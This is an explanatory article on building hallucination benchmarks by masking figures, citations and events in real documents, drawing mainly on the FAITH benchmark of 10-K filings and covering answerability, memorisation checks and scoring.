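# Building hallucination benchmarks by masking spans of real documents

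## How a hidden span becomes a test item

Large language models sometimes state things that are false, or that the document supplied to them does not support. Researchers call this hallucination and measure it with benchmarks, which are collections of test questions with known answers. Usually people have to write or check those answers one by one. Masked span prediction takes them from existing documents instead. A program hides a figure, a name or a citation in a real text, a model tries to restore it, and the hidden text serves as the right answer.

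*FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) built a benchmark of this kind from the annual reports of large American companies. It tested models from 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, so its scores are weak evidence of how their successors perform, but its construction is still a good guide to the method.

### Hallucinations and the price of labels

A hallucination is output that presents as fact something its source or the world does not support. It is intrinsic if the output contradicts or misrepresents the text the model received. It is extrinsic if the model produced the output from memory and it does not agree with established facts or with the model's training data.

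The "or" in that last definition joins two competing views of extrinsic hallucination. Zhang and colleagues measure it against established facts about the world. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measures it against the training data and treats truth about the world as a separate matter, called factuality. In one of its examples, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. That answer has been out of date since Paris 2024, but it agrees with the training data, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination. In its example of intrinsic hallucination, a user supplies a document in which the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The model replies "Paris", which is true but is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

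Most masked-span tests of hallucination supply a text, so they test for intrinsic hallucination, and the dispute over extrinsic hallucination mostly doesn't affect them. They judge answers against the supplied text, even where it is factually wrong.

To score a model, a benchmark needs a label for every test item: the right answer, or a verdict on whether a given passage is hallucinated. Producing these labels, called annotation, is the main expense. In a pilot study for their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues had at least two financial experts look at each of 1,124 numbers from company reports, with a senior reviewer to settle disagreements. This required at least 2,248 expert judgements, and the main question was only whether a reader could work out the number from the rest of the report.

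Labelling a model's own output is harder still, because the annotator has to mark the exact words that are wrong. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) set out to combine every available dataset with human labels of this kind. They ended up with six datasets, with 6,461 test examples in total, and still report noisy labels and unclear boundaries between the hallucinated words and their neighbours.

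Such labels also go out of date. A label on a biography that GPT-3.5 wrote applies only to that biography, and a newer model will write a different one with different mistakes. Matching words in the output to the evidence in the input is a particularly laborious kind of annotation, and Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, call it impractical to repeat for every new model or subject area.

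### One item, from sentence to score

The benchmark's project page, *FAITH* (2025), shows a shortened sample item. The masked sentence begins "Total reserves were [MASK]", and the gold answer, the original text of the masked span, is "55.5 MMBOE". MMBOE stands for million barrels of oil equivalent, a unit for oil and gas reserves.

The item starts as an ordinary sentence in a report. A program finds the number in it, extends the selection to include the unit, and replaces the selected text with the placeholder [MASK]. It stores the removed text ("55.5 MMBOE" in this example) as the gold answer, along with its position (characters 182 to 192). It then attaches the context, which is all the model may read when it fills the blank. In this example, the context is the report's tables, the sentence that introduces each table, and the sentences just before and after the masked one.

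The sample item is also labeled A, for direct lookup, which means the answer is in a single table cell. Other items need a calculation, such as the change in a figure between two years.

The tested model then receives a prompt that tells it to act as a financial analyst. The prompt contains the tables, the masked sentence with its surrounding sentences, and a hint about the type of value that belongs in the blank. The model must write out its reasoning and then give a final answer in a fixed format.

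A scoring program compares that answer with the gold answer in two parts, number and unit, without human review. It converts both numbers to a common scale and rounds them to the precision of the less precise one. A reply of "55.48 MMBOE" would pass because it rounds to 55.5. A reply of "58.5 MMBOE" would fail, and a bare "55.5" would match the number but not the unit.

In symbols, let s be a sentence in the document and m the span to hide. Replacing m with the placeholder gives the masked sentence s̃. Call the context C and the tested model f. The model's prediction m̂ is then

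m̂ = f(s̃, C)

and the item counts as correct if m̂ matches m under the scoring rule. Accuracy over n items is the number of matches divided by n. For the i-th sentence of a report, Zhang and colleagues define the context as

Cᵢ = {T, P, sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ₊₁}

where T is the set of tables, P the set of sentences that introduce them, and the last two terms are the neighbouring sentences.

The survey *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) gives an older, more general definition of the fill-in-the-blank task, in which the model learns a function F such that A = F(C − {A}), where A is a word or name from the passage C. The passage with the word removed is both the question and the evidence. Zhang and colleagues keep the masked sentence s̃ separate from C, which lets a tester change the evidence without changing the question. If the tester removes C, the test becomes closed-book, and the model has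 only the masked sentence and whatever it learned in training. A model that still answers "55.5 MMBOE" may have memorised the report or guessed correctly from the sentence.

### Who writes the answer, and who checks the blank

Nobody has to write the gold answer because the company already wrote it, in a document it had legal reasons to get right. Because the label is a fact about the report, it stays valid whichever model is tested, and the same item can be used on a model released next year.

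Many of the numbers in the company's report have no support elsewhere in the text. In the pilot study, the experts judged only 300 of the 1,124 spans (27%) answerable, meaning that a reader could work them out from the context.

Leaving an unanswerable blank in the benchmark distorts its scores. A model that guesses will almost always be wrong, and the benchmark will record a hallucination even though a perfect reader would also have failed. The right response is to abstain by replying that the answer cannot be determined, but plain accuracy gives abstention a zero, the same score as an invented figure.

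A blank can also have several correct answers or a wrong gold answer. Zhang and colleagues give the example "The company's [MASK] has improved", where revenue, profit margin and cash flow would all fit. They also imagine a report that gives operating income as $500 million in a table but $500 thousand in the masked sentence. A model that reads the table correctly would be marked wrong because of the typing error. A benchmark's label noise is the share of its items whose gold answer is wrong, not unique or not recoverable.

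Some check is therefore unavoidable, though people need not do all of it. For the main part of their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues used three language models to judge whether each span was answerable, and kept a span only when all three classified it as answerable. The experts in the pilot tested how far those models could be trusted. This takes much less work than writing or verifying every answer by hand, but it does qualify the claim that the labels require no work.

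### Two uses of a filled blank

Everything so far concerns one use of the method, which is to score a model by having it fill the blank and treating the original text as the label.

The blank can also be used to test a detector, a system that judges whether a text, or which part of it, is hallucinated. A second model, which is not under test, fills the blank. If it writes "61.2 MMBOE" into the sentence about reserves, the detector receives that sentence, perhaps with the table, and should flag "61.2". The test's builder knows where the change is because a program made it. HADES, a 2022 dataset with labels on individual words, grew out of this idea.

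Comparing the new text with the original shows where they differ, but a difference is not always an error. The second model may write "55.5 MMBOE" again or express the same quantity in other words. Names and descriptions leave far more room for a replacement that is different but still true. A person or an automated check therefore has to establish that the new text is false.

Both uses differ from masking as a way of training models. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) describes how BERT, a language model from 2018, learned to fill in words that its developers had hidden at random positions in text. The procedure looks similar, but training uses every prediction to adjust the model, and the individual blanks don't need to be fair. A hidden "the" is useful for training, and so is a hidden word that no reader could guess. A benchmark scores the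 model without changing it, so a bad blank directly affects the score.

Masked prediction can also detect hallucinations directly. Yamada and Arase observe that a word in a faithful summary is usually predictable from the source, while a hallucinated word is not. Their system hides the words of a model's output one at a time and uses a small language model to find the best match for each in the input text. If the best match is weak, the system flags the word. In their example, a law applies to employers with "four to fifteen" employees but the model's output has "twenty or more", so the system should flag "twenty". On answers to questions, the system found 82.7% of the hallucinated text, but only 40.9% of what it flagged was hallucinated.

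That system hides a word in model-written text to check whether the word is correct, whereas a FAITH-type benchmark hides words in human-written text and uses them as the correct answers.

### From readability tests to chat models

The fill-in-the-blank test is much older than language models. Taylor (1953), in *Cloze Procedure*, proposed measuring how readable a text is by deleting words from a passage, asking people to restore them, and counting how often they succeed. The name comes from "closure", the Gestalt psychology term for the tendency to see a broken circle as whole. Taylor deleted words mechanically, and he contrasted this with school exams in which the examiner picks the missing words to test particular facts. Matuschak (2022), in notes on Taylor's paper, complains that later users of the word "cloze" have lost this distinction. By Taylor's distinction, FAITH, which hides only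 numbers, is closer to the school exam. Computer scientists took up the idea on a large scale in 2015 and 2016, when they needed more reading tests for machines than people could write. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, name the shortage of human-annotated data as a key obstacle in the field. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, made about a million questions by blanking out names in the bullet-point summaries of news articles, where earlier collections had held hundreds of examples. Hill, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *The Goldilocks Principle*, used 98 children's books to generate 669,343 training questions. In each question, the model read 20 sentences and chose the word missing from the 21st from ten candidates. People needed the 20 sentences to restore names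 and nouns but could restore common verbs and prepositions without them, which is a good reason to hide names and figures if the aim is to test reading. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Consensus Attention-based Neural Networks for Chinese Reading Comprehension*, made 870,710 training questions from roughly 60,000 Chinese news articles. They hid only nouns that occurred at least twice in an article, so that one copy of the answer always stayed visible.

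All of these tests supplied a text to read. Petroni and colleagues removed the text to find out what a model had stored during training. Their test, LAMA, turned facts from databases into sentences such as "Dante was born in [Mask]", and measured how highly the model ranked the right word in a fixed vocabulary of about 21,000. This is closer to a test for extrinsic hallucination, but the results needed careful reading. According to the review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), later studies found that BERT's accuracy fell sharply when a tester added a negation or an irrelevant statement, and that the model could guess some answers from superficial cues in the wording. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) added context documents to the same LAMA questions to see how the predictions changed. Hallucination tests for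 chat models also supply context, but drop most of the older restrictions. LAMA allowed only answers of a single token, which is a word or piece of a word. A chat model can write an answer of any length, so the gold answer can be a phrase that includes a unit, and the scoring has to allow for different ways of writing it. The context is also longer. In the main part of FAITH it averages 12,843 characters, with 19.2 tables per report. The hidden figure need not appear in those tables, as long as the model can calculate it from figures that do.

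## Choosing the documents and what the model may read

What the model may read determines which failure a blank measures. Suppose a model fills "Total reserves were [MASK]" with "58.5 MMBOE" when the company reported 55.5. If the prompt contained the company's tables, the model failed to follow its source, so the answer is an intrinsic hallucination. If the run was closed-book, with only the sentence in the prompt, the model either recalled the figure incorrectly or never learned it, and it gave a number instead of abstaining.

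### What FAITH takes from an annual report

Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure how well models follow a source, so they needed documents that contain both claims and the evidence for them. They chose the 10-K reports filed in 2024 by companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. A 10-K is the annual report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires from listed companies. From each report they used only Item 7, in which management discusses the year's results, because it has a lot of prose about figures and is still of manageable length.

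A program first extracts each table and the sentence immediately before it, which serves as context because it often explains what the table covers. Extracting this material first ensures that no sentence appears in both the evidence and the test. The program then converts the rest of Item 7 to plain text and splits it into sentences with spaCy, a language-processing library. Extra rules rejoin sentences that the conversion broke into fragments. The program draws ten sentences at random from each report, and after later filtering the main part of the benchmark has 1,122 sentences from 453 companies.

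The context omits the full financial statements (Item 8) and all prose except the two sentences next to the blank. A figure supported only by the omitted material is unanswerable in this benchmark, even though a reader with the whole report could find it. A wider context would make some of these blanks answerable, but it would also make the hidden figure more likely to appear word for word in another sentence, so the benchmark would test table reading less.

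The program locates Item 7 by searching for keywords, and Zhang and colleagues supplemented the search with manual curation. They do not report how many filings needed it.

### Why filings suit the method

The gold answer can only be as reliable as the document it comes from. Zhang and colleagues chose 10-Ks because regulation and careful editing make contradictions less likely. The audit adds some protection. It covers the financial statements in Item 8 and not management's discussion, but auditors must read the discussion and consider whether it conflicts with the statements.

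When a sentence contradicts a table, the benchmark penalises a model that reads the table correctly. It also rewards a model that ignores the table and remembers the published sentence, behaviour it should penalise. Zhang and colleagues rely on the quality of the filings to limit these contradictions and don't report how many remain.

Combining several filings can create a contradiction even if nobody made a mistake, because companies sometimes restate earlier results, for example after a change in accounting rules. *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents* (Ye, 2026) lists the 2017 revenue of the chipmaker AMD as $5.329 billion in the original report and $5.253 billion after restatement. If a benchmark took the sentence from one year's filing and the table from the next, that item's label would be wrong. FAITH avoids this by taking both from the same filing.

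### Blanks without a source text

The closed-book case needs a different document collection, because the builder has to know what a model could have learned in training. For *Entity Cloze By Date*, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to find things that first appeared between 2017 and 2021, such as the Apple Card, Hurricane Ida and RNA vaccines. They organised their collection by the earliest recorded date for each. A model whose training data ends in 2019 cannot have read about something that first appeared in 2021. The date a Wikipedia article was created would be a poorer guide, since a new article may be about an ancient queen.

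The sentences come from articles of at least 500 words in a September 2021 copy of English Wikipedia. Onoe and colleagues set aside each article's first paragraph, which usually defines the subject, and sampled later sentences that mention the subject by name. They then masked spans that start no more than ten words after the name. Half the spans are noun phrases, and the other half are random runs of one to five words. In one example, "mRNA vaccines do not affect or reprogram [MASK]", the gold answer is "DNA inside the cell".

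The dataset has about 35,000 masked sentences on 2,106 subjects, and another 8,000 on popular subjects from any period. The dated part excludes people, because a person's year of birth is a poor indicator of when they became known.

Onoe and colleagues checked that the blanks depended on their subjects by replacing each subject's name with "the entity". This raised the median perplexity of the hidden text by 32.2%. Without the ten-word limit, the increase was only 25.9%, so the limit selected blanks more closely related to the subject.

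Perplexity measures how unexpected a piece of text is to a model. For a hidden span of T tokens w₁ … w_T, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ ln p(wₜ) )

where p(wₜ) is the probability that the model gives to each correct token, given the sentence and the tokens before it. A perplexity of 13 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 13 equally likely tokens. Onoe and colleagues compared three small models, first on the masked sentence alone and then with the first sentence of the Wikipedia article in front of it as a definition.

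| Model | Input | Popular subjects | New in 2017–2019 | New in 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | sentence only | 13.02 | 15.39 | 19.43 |
| T5 | with definition | 11.04 | 11.73 | 13.60 |
| BART | sentence only | 22.70 | 21.09 | 28.79 |
| BART | with definition | 21.10 | 17.66 | 22.00 |
| GPT-Neo | sentence only | 28.61 | 27.81 | 33.36 |
| GPT-Neo | with definition | 23.19 | 19.09 | 22.33 |

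All three models did worst on the newest subjects, and the definition helped most with those subjects. This fits the idea that context helps more when a model has learned less about the subject, with two caveats. GPT-Neo's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, so it covered some of the "new" subjects. T5 also improved when given the definition of a random other subject, from 19.43 to 17.34 on the newest group, so roughly a third of its gain there may have nothing to do with the information in the definition. BART and GPT-Neo got worse with a random definition.

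These results measure knowledge more than hallucination, because a model can give the right words a low probability without asserting something false. Most of the blanks are also very hard to restore exactly. T5's ten best guesses included the original wording for only 28.2% of the blanks about popular subjects and 20.8% of those about subjects from 2020, so counting every miss as a hallucination would make no sense. A closed-book hallucination test needs narrower blanks, such as dates or amounts, and has to let the model abstain.

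### How well models remember company figures

Memory is also a problem for benchmarks that do supply a source. Public filings may be in a model's training data, and a model that correctly fills a blank by recalling the report gets the same score as if it had read the tables in the prompt.

*Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (Shah, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models remember by asking 197,011 questions, without any documents, about the revenue of 17,621 American companies in individual years from 1980 to 2022. An answer counted as right if it was within 10% of the true figure. Llama-3-70B, an open model from 2024, was right for 54.17% of companies for 2017 but only 6.32% for 1995. A tenfold increase in a company's market value multiplied the model's odds of a right answer by about 2.7. It also multiplied the odds of a wrong number by about 1.2, probably because the model was more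 likely to give a figure for a familiar company. FAITH draws on the S&P 500, so its companies are among those that models are likely to remember best.

Newer models can remember much more. Ye tested models on 126 revenue figures from 19 companies for 2018 to 2024, and accepted answers within 5%. Qwen3.8-27B was right in 49.2% of attempts and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 84.1%. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) also reports that models recall exact economic and financial values from before their training cutoff, and that telling them to respect a historical boundary does not prevent this.

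Revenue is easy to remember, though, because it appears in press releases, news articles and databases, while many of the figures in Item 7 appear in few places outside the filing. FAITH is also stricter, because it accepts only differences that rounding can explain. Models therefore probably remember a much smaller share of FAITH's answers than of revenue figures, but no published result settles the question. Zhang and colleagues report no closed-book run in the paper, its appendix or the project page. Their prompt has no field for the company's name, but the tables and sentences can still identify the company. For example, one masked sentence names a shopping center, its town and the date on which a fund bought into it.

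### Checks for recall

The most convincing check for memorisation is to use documents from after the model's training cutoff. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives some evidence that this works. In its test, a model receives only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and has to predict whether the outcome was up, down or unknown. For one date in July 2020, Llama-3.3-70B gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. When the date fell in a year after its training data ended, the model abstained. Memorisation would have caused a drop in performance on the most recent reports in *EDINET-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of Japanese annual reports, but the paper found no such drop. It still concludes that only reports from after the cutoff would rule memorisation out. *FinVerBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find errors in financial statements, allows invented companies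 as an alternative.

Masked-span benchmarks are easy to update with new documents, because a builder can run the same program on next year's filings. *Can MLLMs "Read" What is Missing?* (Guo, Huang and Fang, 2026), for example, takes its newly collected papers and webpages only from after June 2025. New documents protect against memorized answers only until a model with a later training cutoff is released. The protection is also incomplete for annual reports, which repeat the previous year's figures for comparison. A model may have seen those figures in the earlier report, so the builder should mask only figures for the latest year.

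A closed-book run is cheaper and works on any collection. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over long texts, used one as a filter. Three models tried all 1,604 questions without the text, with instructions to abstain if unsure. *RECON* then removed the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two of the models answered correctly. Requiring two models makes it less likely that one lucky guess removes a good question, but it also keeps questions that only one model has memorised.

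*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) uses a weaker version of this check on company reports, measuring how strongly accuracy depends on whether a search system found the relevant passages. The paper acknowledges that an incomplete set of passages sometimes still contains the main figure, so a right answer in that condition may come from reading the passages.

A third option is to hide who the document is about, as Hermann and colleagues did when they replaced the names in their news questions with codes. This is much less reliable for filings. Ye replaced company names and other identifiers but kept the dates and numbers, then showed models three passages about each company. Qwen still named the company in 65.6% of cases and DeepSeek in 79.2%. Models did worse in *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), where they saw masked stock-market data and the strongest of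 ten included the right stock among its five guesses only 10.2% of the time. A filing also describes products, places and deals. Removing those descriptions would hide the company better, but it would also remove information the task may need. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) examines this problem. Numbers are an obstacle in a masked-span test because they may identify the company, but the model needs them to fill the blank.

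The remaining check is to change the evidence. In the reserves example, a program could change 55.5 to 48.3 in both the table and the gold answer. A model that replies "48.3 MMBOE" has read the table, while a reply of "55.5 MMBOE" suggests it answered from memory. Any other number is a different kind of mistake. Keeping the document consistent is difficult. If the table also lists the oil and gas reserves that make up the total, the program has to change those too, along with any percentage or neighbouring sentence that depends on them. Otherwise the document may contradict itself, which makes the label unreliable.

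In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) swapped or altered facts in a football database, such as clubs' stadiums and players' birth dates, and asked 214 matched questions about the original and the altered version. GPT-5.4-Mini answered every simple lookup correctly in both versions. On the 74 questions that required several steps across tables, its accuracy fell from 77.0% to 58.1%, a difference of 14 questions. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost only 5.4 points on the same questions.

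Wang and Liu conclude that models fall back on familiar facts when the reasoning gets harder. In support, they read the models' explanations and found that many relied on real-world facts that the altered tables contradicted. But they have not yet checked systematically whether the wrong answers match the original values, or done a closed-book run to show which facts each model knew, so some of the drop could have other causes. The result still suggests that in FAITH-type benchmarks this check is more important for blanks that need a calculation than for direct lookups.

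### What the gap between two runs proves

Suppose a model fills 100 blanks and gets 90 right with the context and 30 without it, a gap of 60 points. These scores don't determine how many blanks it gets right both times. The table gives the smallest and largest possible numbers.

| Result for each blank | Largest overlap | Smallest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both runs | 30 | 20 |
| Right only with the context | 60 | 70 |
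| Right only without the context | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong in both runs | 10 | 0 |

Apart from random variation between runs, the context made the difference for at least 60 blanks, so the model did not get its 90% just by repeating what it could recall without the tables. If the tester removes the 30 blanks that the model filled correctly without context, 70 remain. The model got between 60 and 70 of these right with the context, a score of 86% to 100%. Calculating the exact score requires the results for each blank, which is a good reason to publish them along with the averages.

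The gap doesn't show how the model filled the blanks it got right in both runs. It may have read the table, remembered the figure, or done both. Some of those answers may not involve memory at all, because the rest of the sentence can imply them. In "Revenue doubled from $5 million to [MASK]", anyone can work out the answer without having seen the report.

The gap also doesn't prove that the model read the answer in the other 60 cases. The tables may have helped it recognise the company and recall a figure that it could not retrieve from the sentence alone. Lopez-Lira and colleagues similarly argue that any evidence of memorisation is only a lower bound on what a model has stored. Changing the table and the gold answer together can distinguish reading from recall, which a second closed-book run cannot do.

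The 70 blanks that the model failed to fill without the context could include both abstentions and invented figures. One model might abstain on 65 of them and invent five figures, while another might invent all 70. Both would score 30%, but the second would be far more prone to extrinsic hallucination. Shah and colleagues distinguish these cases by recording whether each answer was right, wrong or contained no number.

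## Choosing which spans to mask

In the sentence about oil and gas reserves, a program could hide "Total reserves", "55.5" or "55.5 MMBOE". If it hides "Total reserves", the model has to name what the figure measures, and "Proved reserves" might fit as well as the original. If it hides only "55.5", there is one right answer, but the visible unit reveals the scale. If it hides "55.5 MMBOE", the model has to find both the number and the unit, and a program can still check the reply.

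The masking rule determines what kind of fact the benchmark tests, how many answers are acceptable, how hard the blank is to fill and how a program can score it. A builder can rarely get all of these right. Masking a whole sentence is closer to what models do when they write, but the answer is harder to score because a sentence has many correct wordings. A number and its unit are easy to score, but masking them tests for only one kind of mistake.

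### Three conditions for a fair blank

Zhang and colleagues require every masked span to meet three conditions. Uniqueness rules out blanks with several correct answers, such as "The company's [MASK] has improved". Consistency rules out hidden text that contradicts the context, such as an operating income on the wrong scale. Answerability requires enough context to work out the hidden text. If a sentence says that revenue rose by [MASK] between 2023 and 2024, the tables or surrounding text must give the revenue for both years.

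The masking rule mainly addresses uniqueness. It limits masking to numbers with a unit or a scale word such as "million", because a specific quantity has fewer alternatives than a word does. Zhang and colleagues rely on the quality of the filings for consistency and on a later filter for answerability, since the sentence alone doesn't show whether the tables support a figure.

Even a masked number can have two correct answers. In "the company's revenue increased by [MASK]", both "10%" and "$5 million" could be true. The prompt therefore includes a hint about whether the answer should be a percentage or an amount.

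### How FAITH finds its spans

The program starts with named-entity recognition, a standard technique for finding names and numerical expressions in a text and giving each a type. Zhang and colleagues use spaCy to find sums of money, percentages, quantities (measurements with a unit) and cardinals (plain numbers). They don't list dates. The model can use a visible year to work out which column of a table to read.

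The recogniser sometimes returns only part of an expression, such as "500" from "$500 million". A second set of rules extends each span to include currency signs, scale words and units such as "per share". Without this step, the word "million" would stay in the sentence and the model would not have to work out the scale. Financial tables often give the scale only once, in a heading, so finding the scale is part of reading the table. The project page, *FAITH Hallucination Benchmark* (2025), also lists energy units and basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) among the units the scoring program recognises.

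The program then makes one item for each span, hiding that span and leaving every other figure in the sentence visible. The main part of the benchmark has 2,406 blanks in 1,122 sentences, or about 2.1 per sentence. Blanks from the same sentence share their context and often their subject, so they provide less statistical evidence than 2,406 independent blanks would.

The hint specifies that the answer is "a single positive value", so a loss or a decrease should be written without the brackets or minus sign that tables often use. The hint also keeps the benchmark from testing whether a model gets the direction of a change right, since the words "increased" and "decreased" remain in the sentence. To test direction, a builder could mask those words instead, but a model that guessed would be right about half the time.

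### What the other figures give away

Suppose a report contains the sentence "Sales rose 8% to $538 million from $497 million", and a table lists both sales figures. All three numbers have units and support from the table, so the program can make three blanks. The table below shows what a model could do without using the company's tables.

| Hidden figure | Calculation from the two visible figures | Result | Correct? |
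|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 538 ÷ 497 − 1 | 8.2%, which rounds to 8% | Yes |
| $538 million | 497 × 1.08 | $537 million | No |
| $497 million | 538 ÷ 1.08 | $498 million | No |

The two amounts determine the percentage, but the percentage and one amount determine the other amount only roughly, because the company rounded the percentage. Growth of "8%" could mean anything from 7.5% to 8.5%, which puts the later amount between $534 million and $539 million. If the numbers were rounder, such as a rise of 8% from $500 million to $540 million, any two of them would determine the third exactly.

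A blank of this kind meets all three of FAITH's conditions. The answerability condition requires only that the tables support the figure, so a model can get credit for reading a table when it just divided two numbers in the sentence. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of their blanks have this problem.

The simplest remedy is to hide every figure that can be worked out from the others. In the example, the program would hide both the percentage and $538 million, and ask for only one of them. However, the visible figures also help the model find the right row of the right table, and a sentence with too many blanks may fit several rows. Testing the model closed-book on each blank is a less drastic check, although it also flags blanks that the model can fill from memory.

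### Four kinds of reasoning

Zhang and colleagues sort blanks by what the model has to do to fill them. In a direct lookup, it copies a single table cell. A comparative calculation uses one metric across periods or categories, such as the change in revenue from one year to the next. A bivariate calculation combines two metrics, such as dividing gross profit by revenue to get gross margin. A multivariate calculation needs three or more metrics or a series of steps.

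| Type | Pilot study | Main part |
|---|---|---|
| Direct lookup | 212 (70.7%) | 1,606 (67.3%) |
| Comparative | 58 (19.3%) | 635 (26.6%) |
| Bivariate | 22 (7.3%) | 135 (5.7%) |
| Multivariate | 8 (2.7%) | 10 (0.4%) |

When a program samples sentences at random from managers' accounts of the year's results, the mix of masked figures reflects the managers' writing habits rather than a deliberate choice. Managers mostly repeat figures from their tables, sometimes compare two years, and seldom mention a number that takes several steps to derive.

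The two columns are not quite comparable, because experts assigned the types in the pilot study and models assigned them in the main part. Each tested model classified its own reasoning, and each blank received the most common label among the models that had answered it correctly. A blank's type therefore depends on which models are tested, unlike its gold answer. The type counts in the main part add up to 2,386 blanks, 20 fewer than the total. The missing 20 probably have no label because no model filled them correctly. If so, the scores for each type leave out the hardest blanks.

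The share of multivariate blanks in the main part is about a sixth of that in the pilot. The different labelling and the pilot's small sample of nine companies may each explain some of the drop. The answerability filter probably contributes too, since Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may remove the most difficult spans.

### Adding more of the rare types

Ten multivariate blanks are too few to measure a model's accuracy precisely. If a model fills eight of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 44% to 97%. Estimating an accuracy near 80% to within five points requires about 250 such blanks. FAITH drew ten sentences from each report, so at the same rate of multivariate blanks per sentence, a builder would have to draw 250 sentences from each report or use 25 times as many reports.

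The alternative is to oversample, which means including the rare types more often than they occur in the documents. The builder then needs to recognise those types before testing any model. An easy first step is to search the tables for the hidden number. If no cell contains it, the blank probably needs a calculation, and a person or a model can sort the remaining candidates.

Oversampling changes the overall score even though the model is the same. Imagine a model that fills 95% of direct lookups correctly, 85% of comparative blanks, 80% of bivariate ones and 50% of multivariate ones. With the pilot's mix it scores 90.8%. With equal numbers of each type it scores 77.5%. Neither figure is wrong, but only the 90.8% describes how the model would do on the figures that companies actually write about. A builder can oversample and still recover that figure by weighting the types:

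A = Σ wₖ aₖ

where aₖ is the model's accuracy on type k and wₖ is the natural share of that type.

The rare blanks are also more likely to be faulty, because each step of a calculation can magnify rounding in the tables. In one example that Zhang and colleagues examine closely, a fund pays [MASK] for a 90% interest in a venture, which buys the Mohawk Commons shopping center for $62.1 million. The gold answer is $20.2 million. This is lower than the $55.9 million a reader would calculate from the visible figures (90% of $62.1 million) because a mortgage covered part of the price.

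The missing information is in the table, which lists an ownership share of 18.1% and a matching $7.2 million share of the debt. The whole debt is therefore 7.2 ÷ 0.181, or about $39.8 million. Subtracting it from the price leaves $22.3 million, and 90% of that is $20.1 million. The gold answer is $20.2 million, which the solution that Zhang and colleagues present as correct reaches only because it shortens 39.78 to 39.7. A model that reasons correctly and calculates exactly would therefore fail this blank. Given the rounding in the table and the sentence, the context places the answer anywhere between about $19.7 million and $20.5 million.

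A builder who oversamples complex calculations should work out the range of answers that the context supports for each one, and accept any reply within it. This is rarely necessary for direct lookups.

### Hiding citations

Besides numbers, a program can find legal citations by rule, because they have a recognisable format. Models are also known to invent them. Han, Burgess and Shareghi (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-based Approaches to Legal Citation Prediction*, built the AusLaw Citation Benchmark from judgments in New South Wales, Australia. They found 82,530 citations of cases that were themselves in the collection. Each item contains the sentence with the citation, with a placeholder in place of the case name, and the sentence before it.

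A language model then read the passage together with the cited case and described why the judge had cited it. If the passage gave too little information, the model had to report that, and Han and colleagues left the item out. Because the model could see the answer, this filter established only that the reason for the citation was clear, not that a reader could name the case. The final dataset has 55,005 items and 18,677 distinct citations.

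In one item, a judge distinguishes a genuine offer of compromise from a demand to capitulate and refers the reader to "the discussion in [CITATION]". The gold answer is the case this judge chose, *Leichhardt Municipal Council v Green* (2004). Courts tend to repeat such principles in many judgments, and a lawyer could reasonably cite another one, so blanks like this often fail the uniqueness condition. Han and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem when they describe a task with several citations per passage as more realistic.

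The blanks are also very hard to fill. General models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored close to zero when they saw only the passage. Even with the description of why the judge cited the case, Claude reached only 15.5% and GPT-4o 0.1%. A much smaller model that Han and colleagues trained on the rest of the dataset reached 51.7% without the description. It did much better on cases that appeared often. It was always right for cases with more than 100 citations, but right less than 40% of the time for those with 20 or fewer. Of the distinct citations, 54% occur only once.

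These scores are a poor measure of hallucination because a model that names a real and suitable case gets the same zero as one that invents a case. To separate the two, a scorer would have to check whether the case exists and whether it supports the sentence. Giving the model a list of candidates would make scoring easier, but it would also prevent the model from inventing a case, which is the failure a hallucination test should catch.

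### Hiding events

A span can also be a whole event. In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) study whether models can suggest plausible content for gaps in historical archives, especially in the records of Black history. They consider some invention useful, so they don't aim to measure hallucination as a fault, but their test has the same form as a masked-span benchmark. They collected documents about 156 little-known people and had OpenAI's o3 model turn them into timelines of one-sentence events. They then hid one event and gave the tested model its date and the rest of the timeline.

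The gold answers are therefore summaries written by a model, so the benchmark loses one of the method's main advantages, which is having original text as the answer. Experts who checked the timelines of 30 people judged 98.3% of the summaries correct.

Sui and colleagues also varied the length of the gap. In one version they revealed the beginning of the event and hid the rest, and in another they hid two or three events in a row. The less they hid, the closer the model's text came to the original. They ran these trials to check that their timelines were coherent, but the trials also show that a benchmark builder can adjust difficulty by changing how much text to hide.

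By contrast, models did better when the hidden event was longer. Without hints, they restored 33.4% of events in the shortest quarter and 46.6% in the longest. The scoring may explain this better than Sui and colleagues' suggestion that longer local context helps, since the model cannot see the event it has to restore. A reply counts as correct if a program rates its meaning as similar enough to the original, and a longer description may offer more points of resemblance.

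The type of event made a larger difference. On average, models restored 44.8% of events about a person's jobs and positions, but only 24.9% of those about beliefs and opinions. Telling the model what type of event was missing usually added two to ten points, so a type hint can make a blank easier as well as less ambiguous. FAITH's hint about percentages and amounts may do the same.

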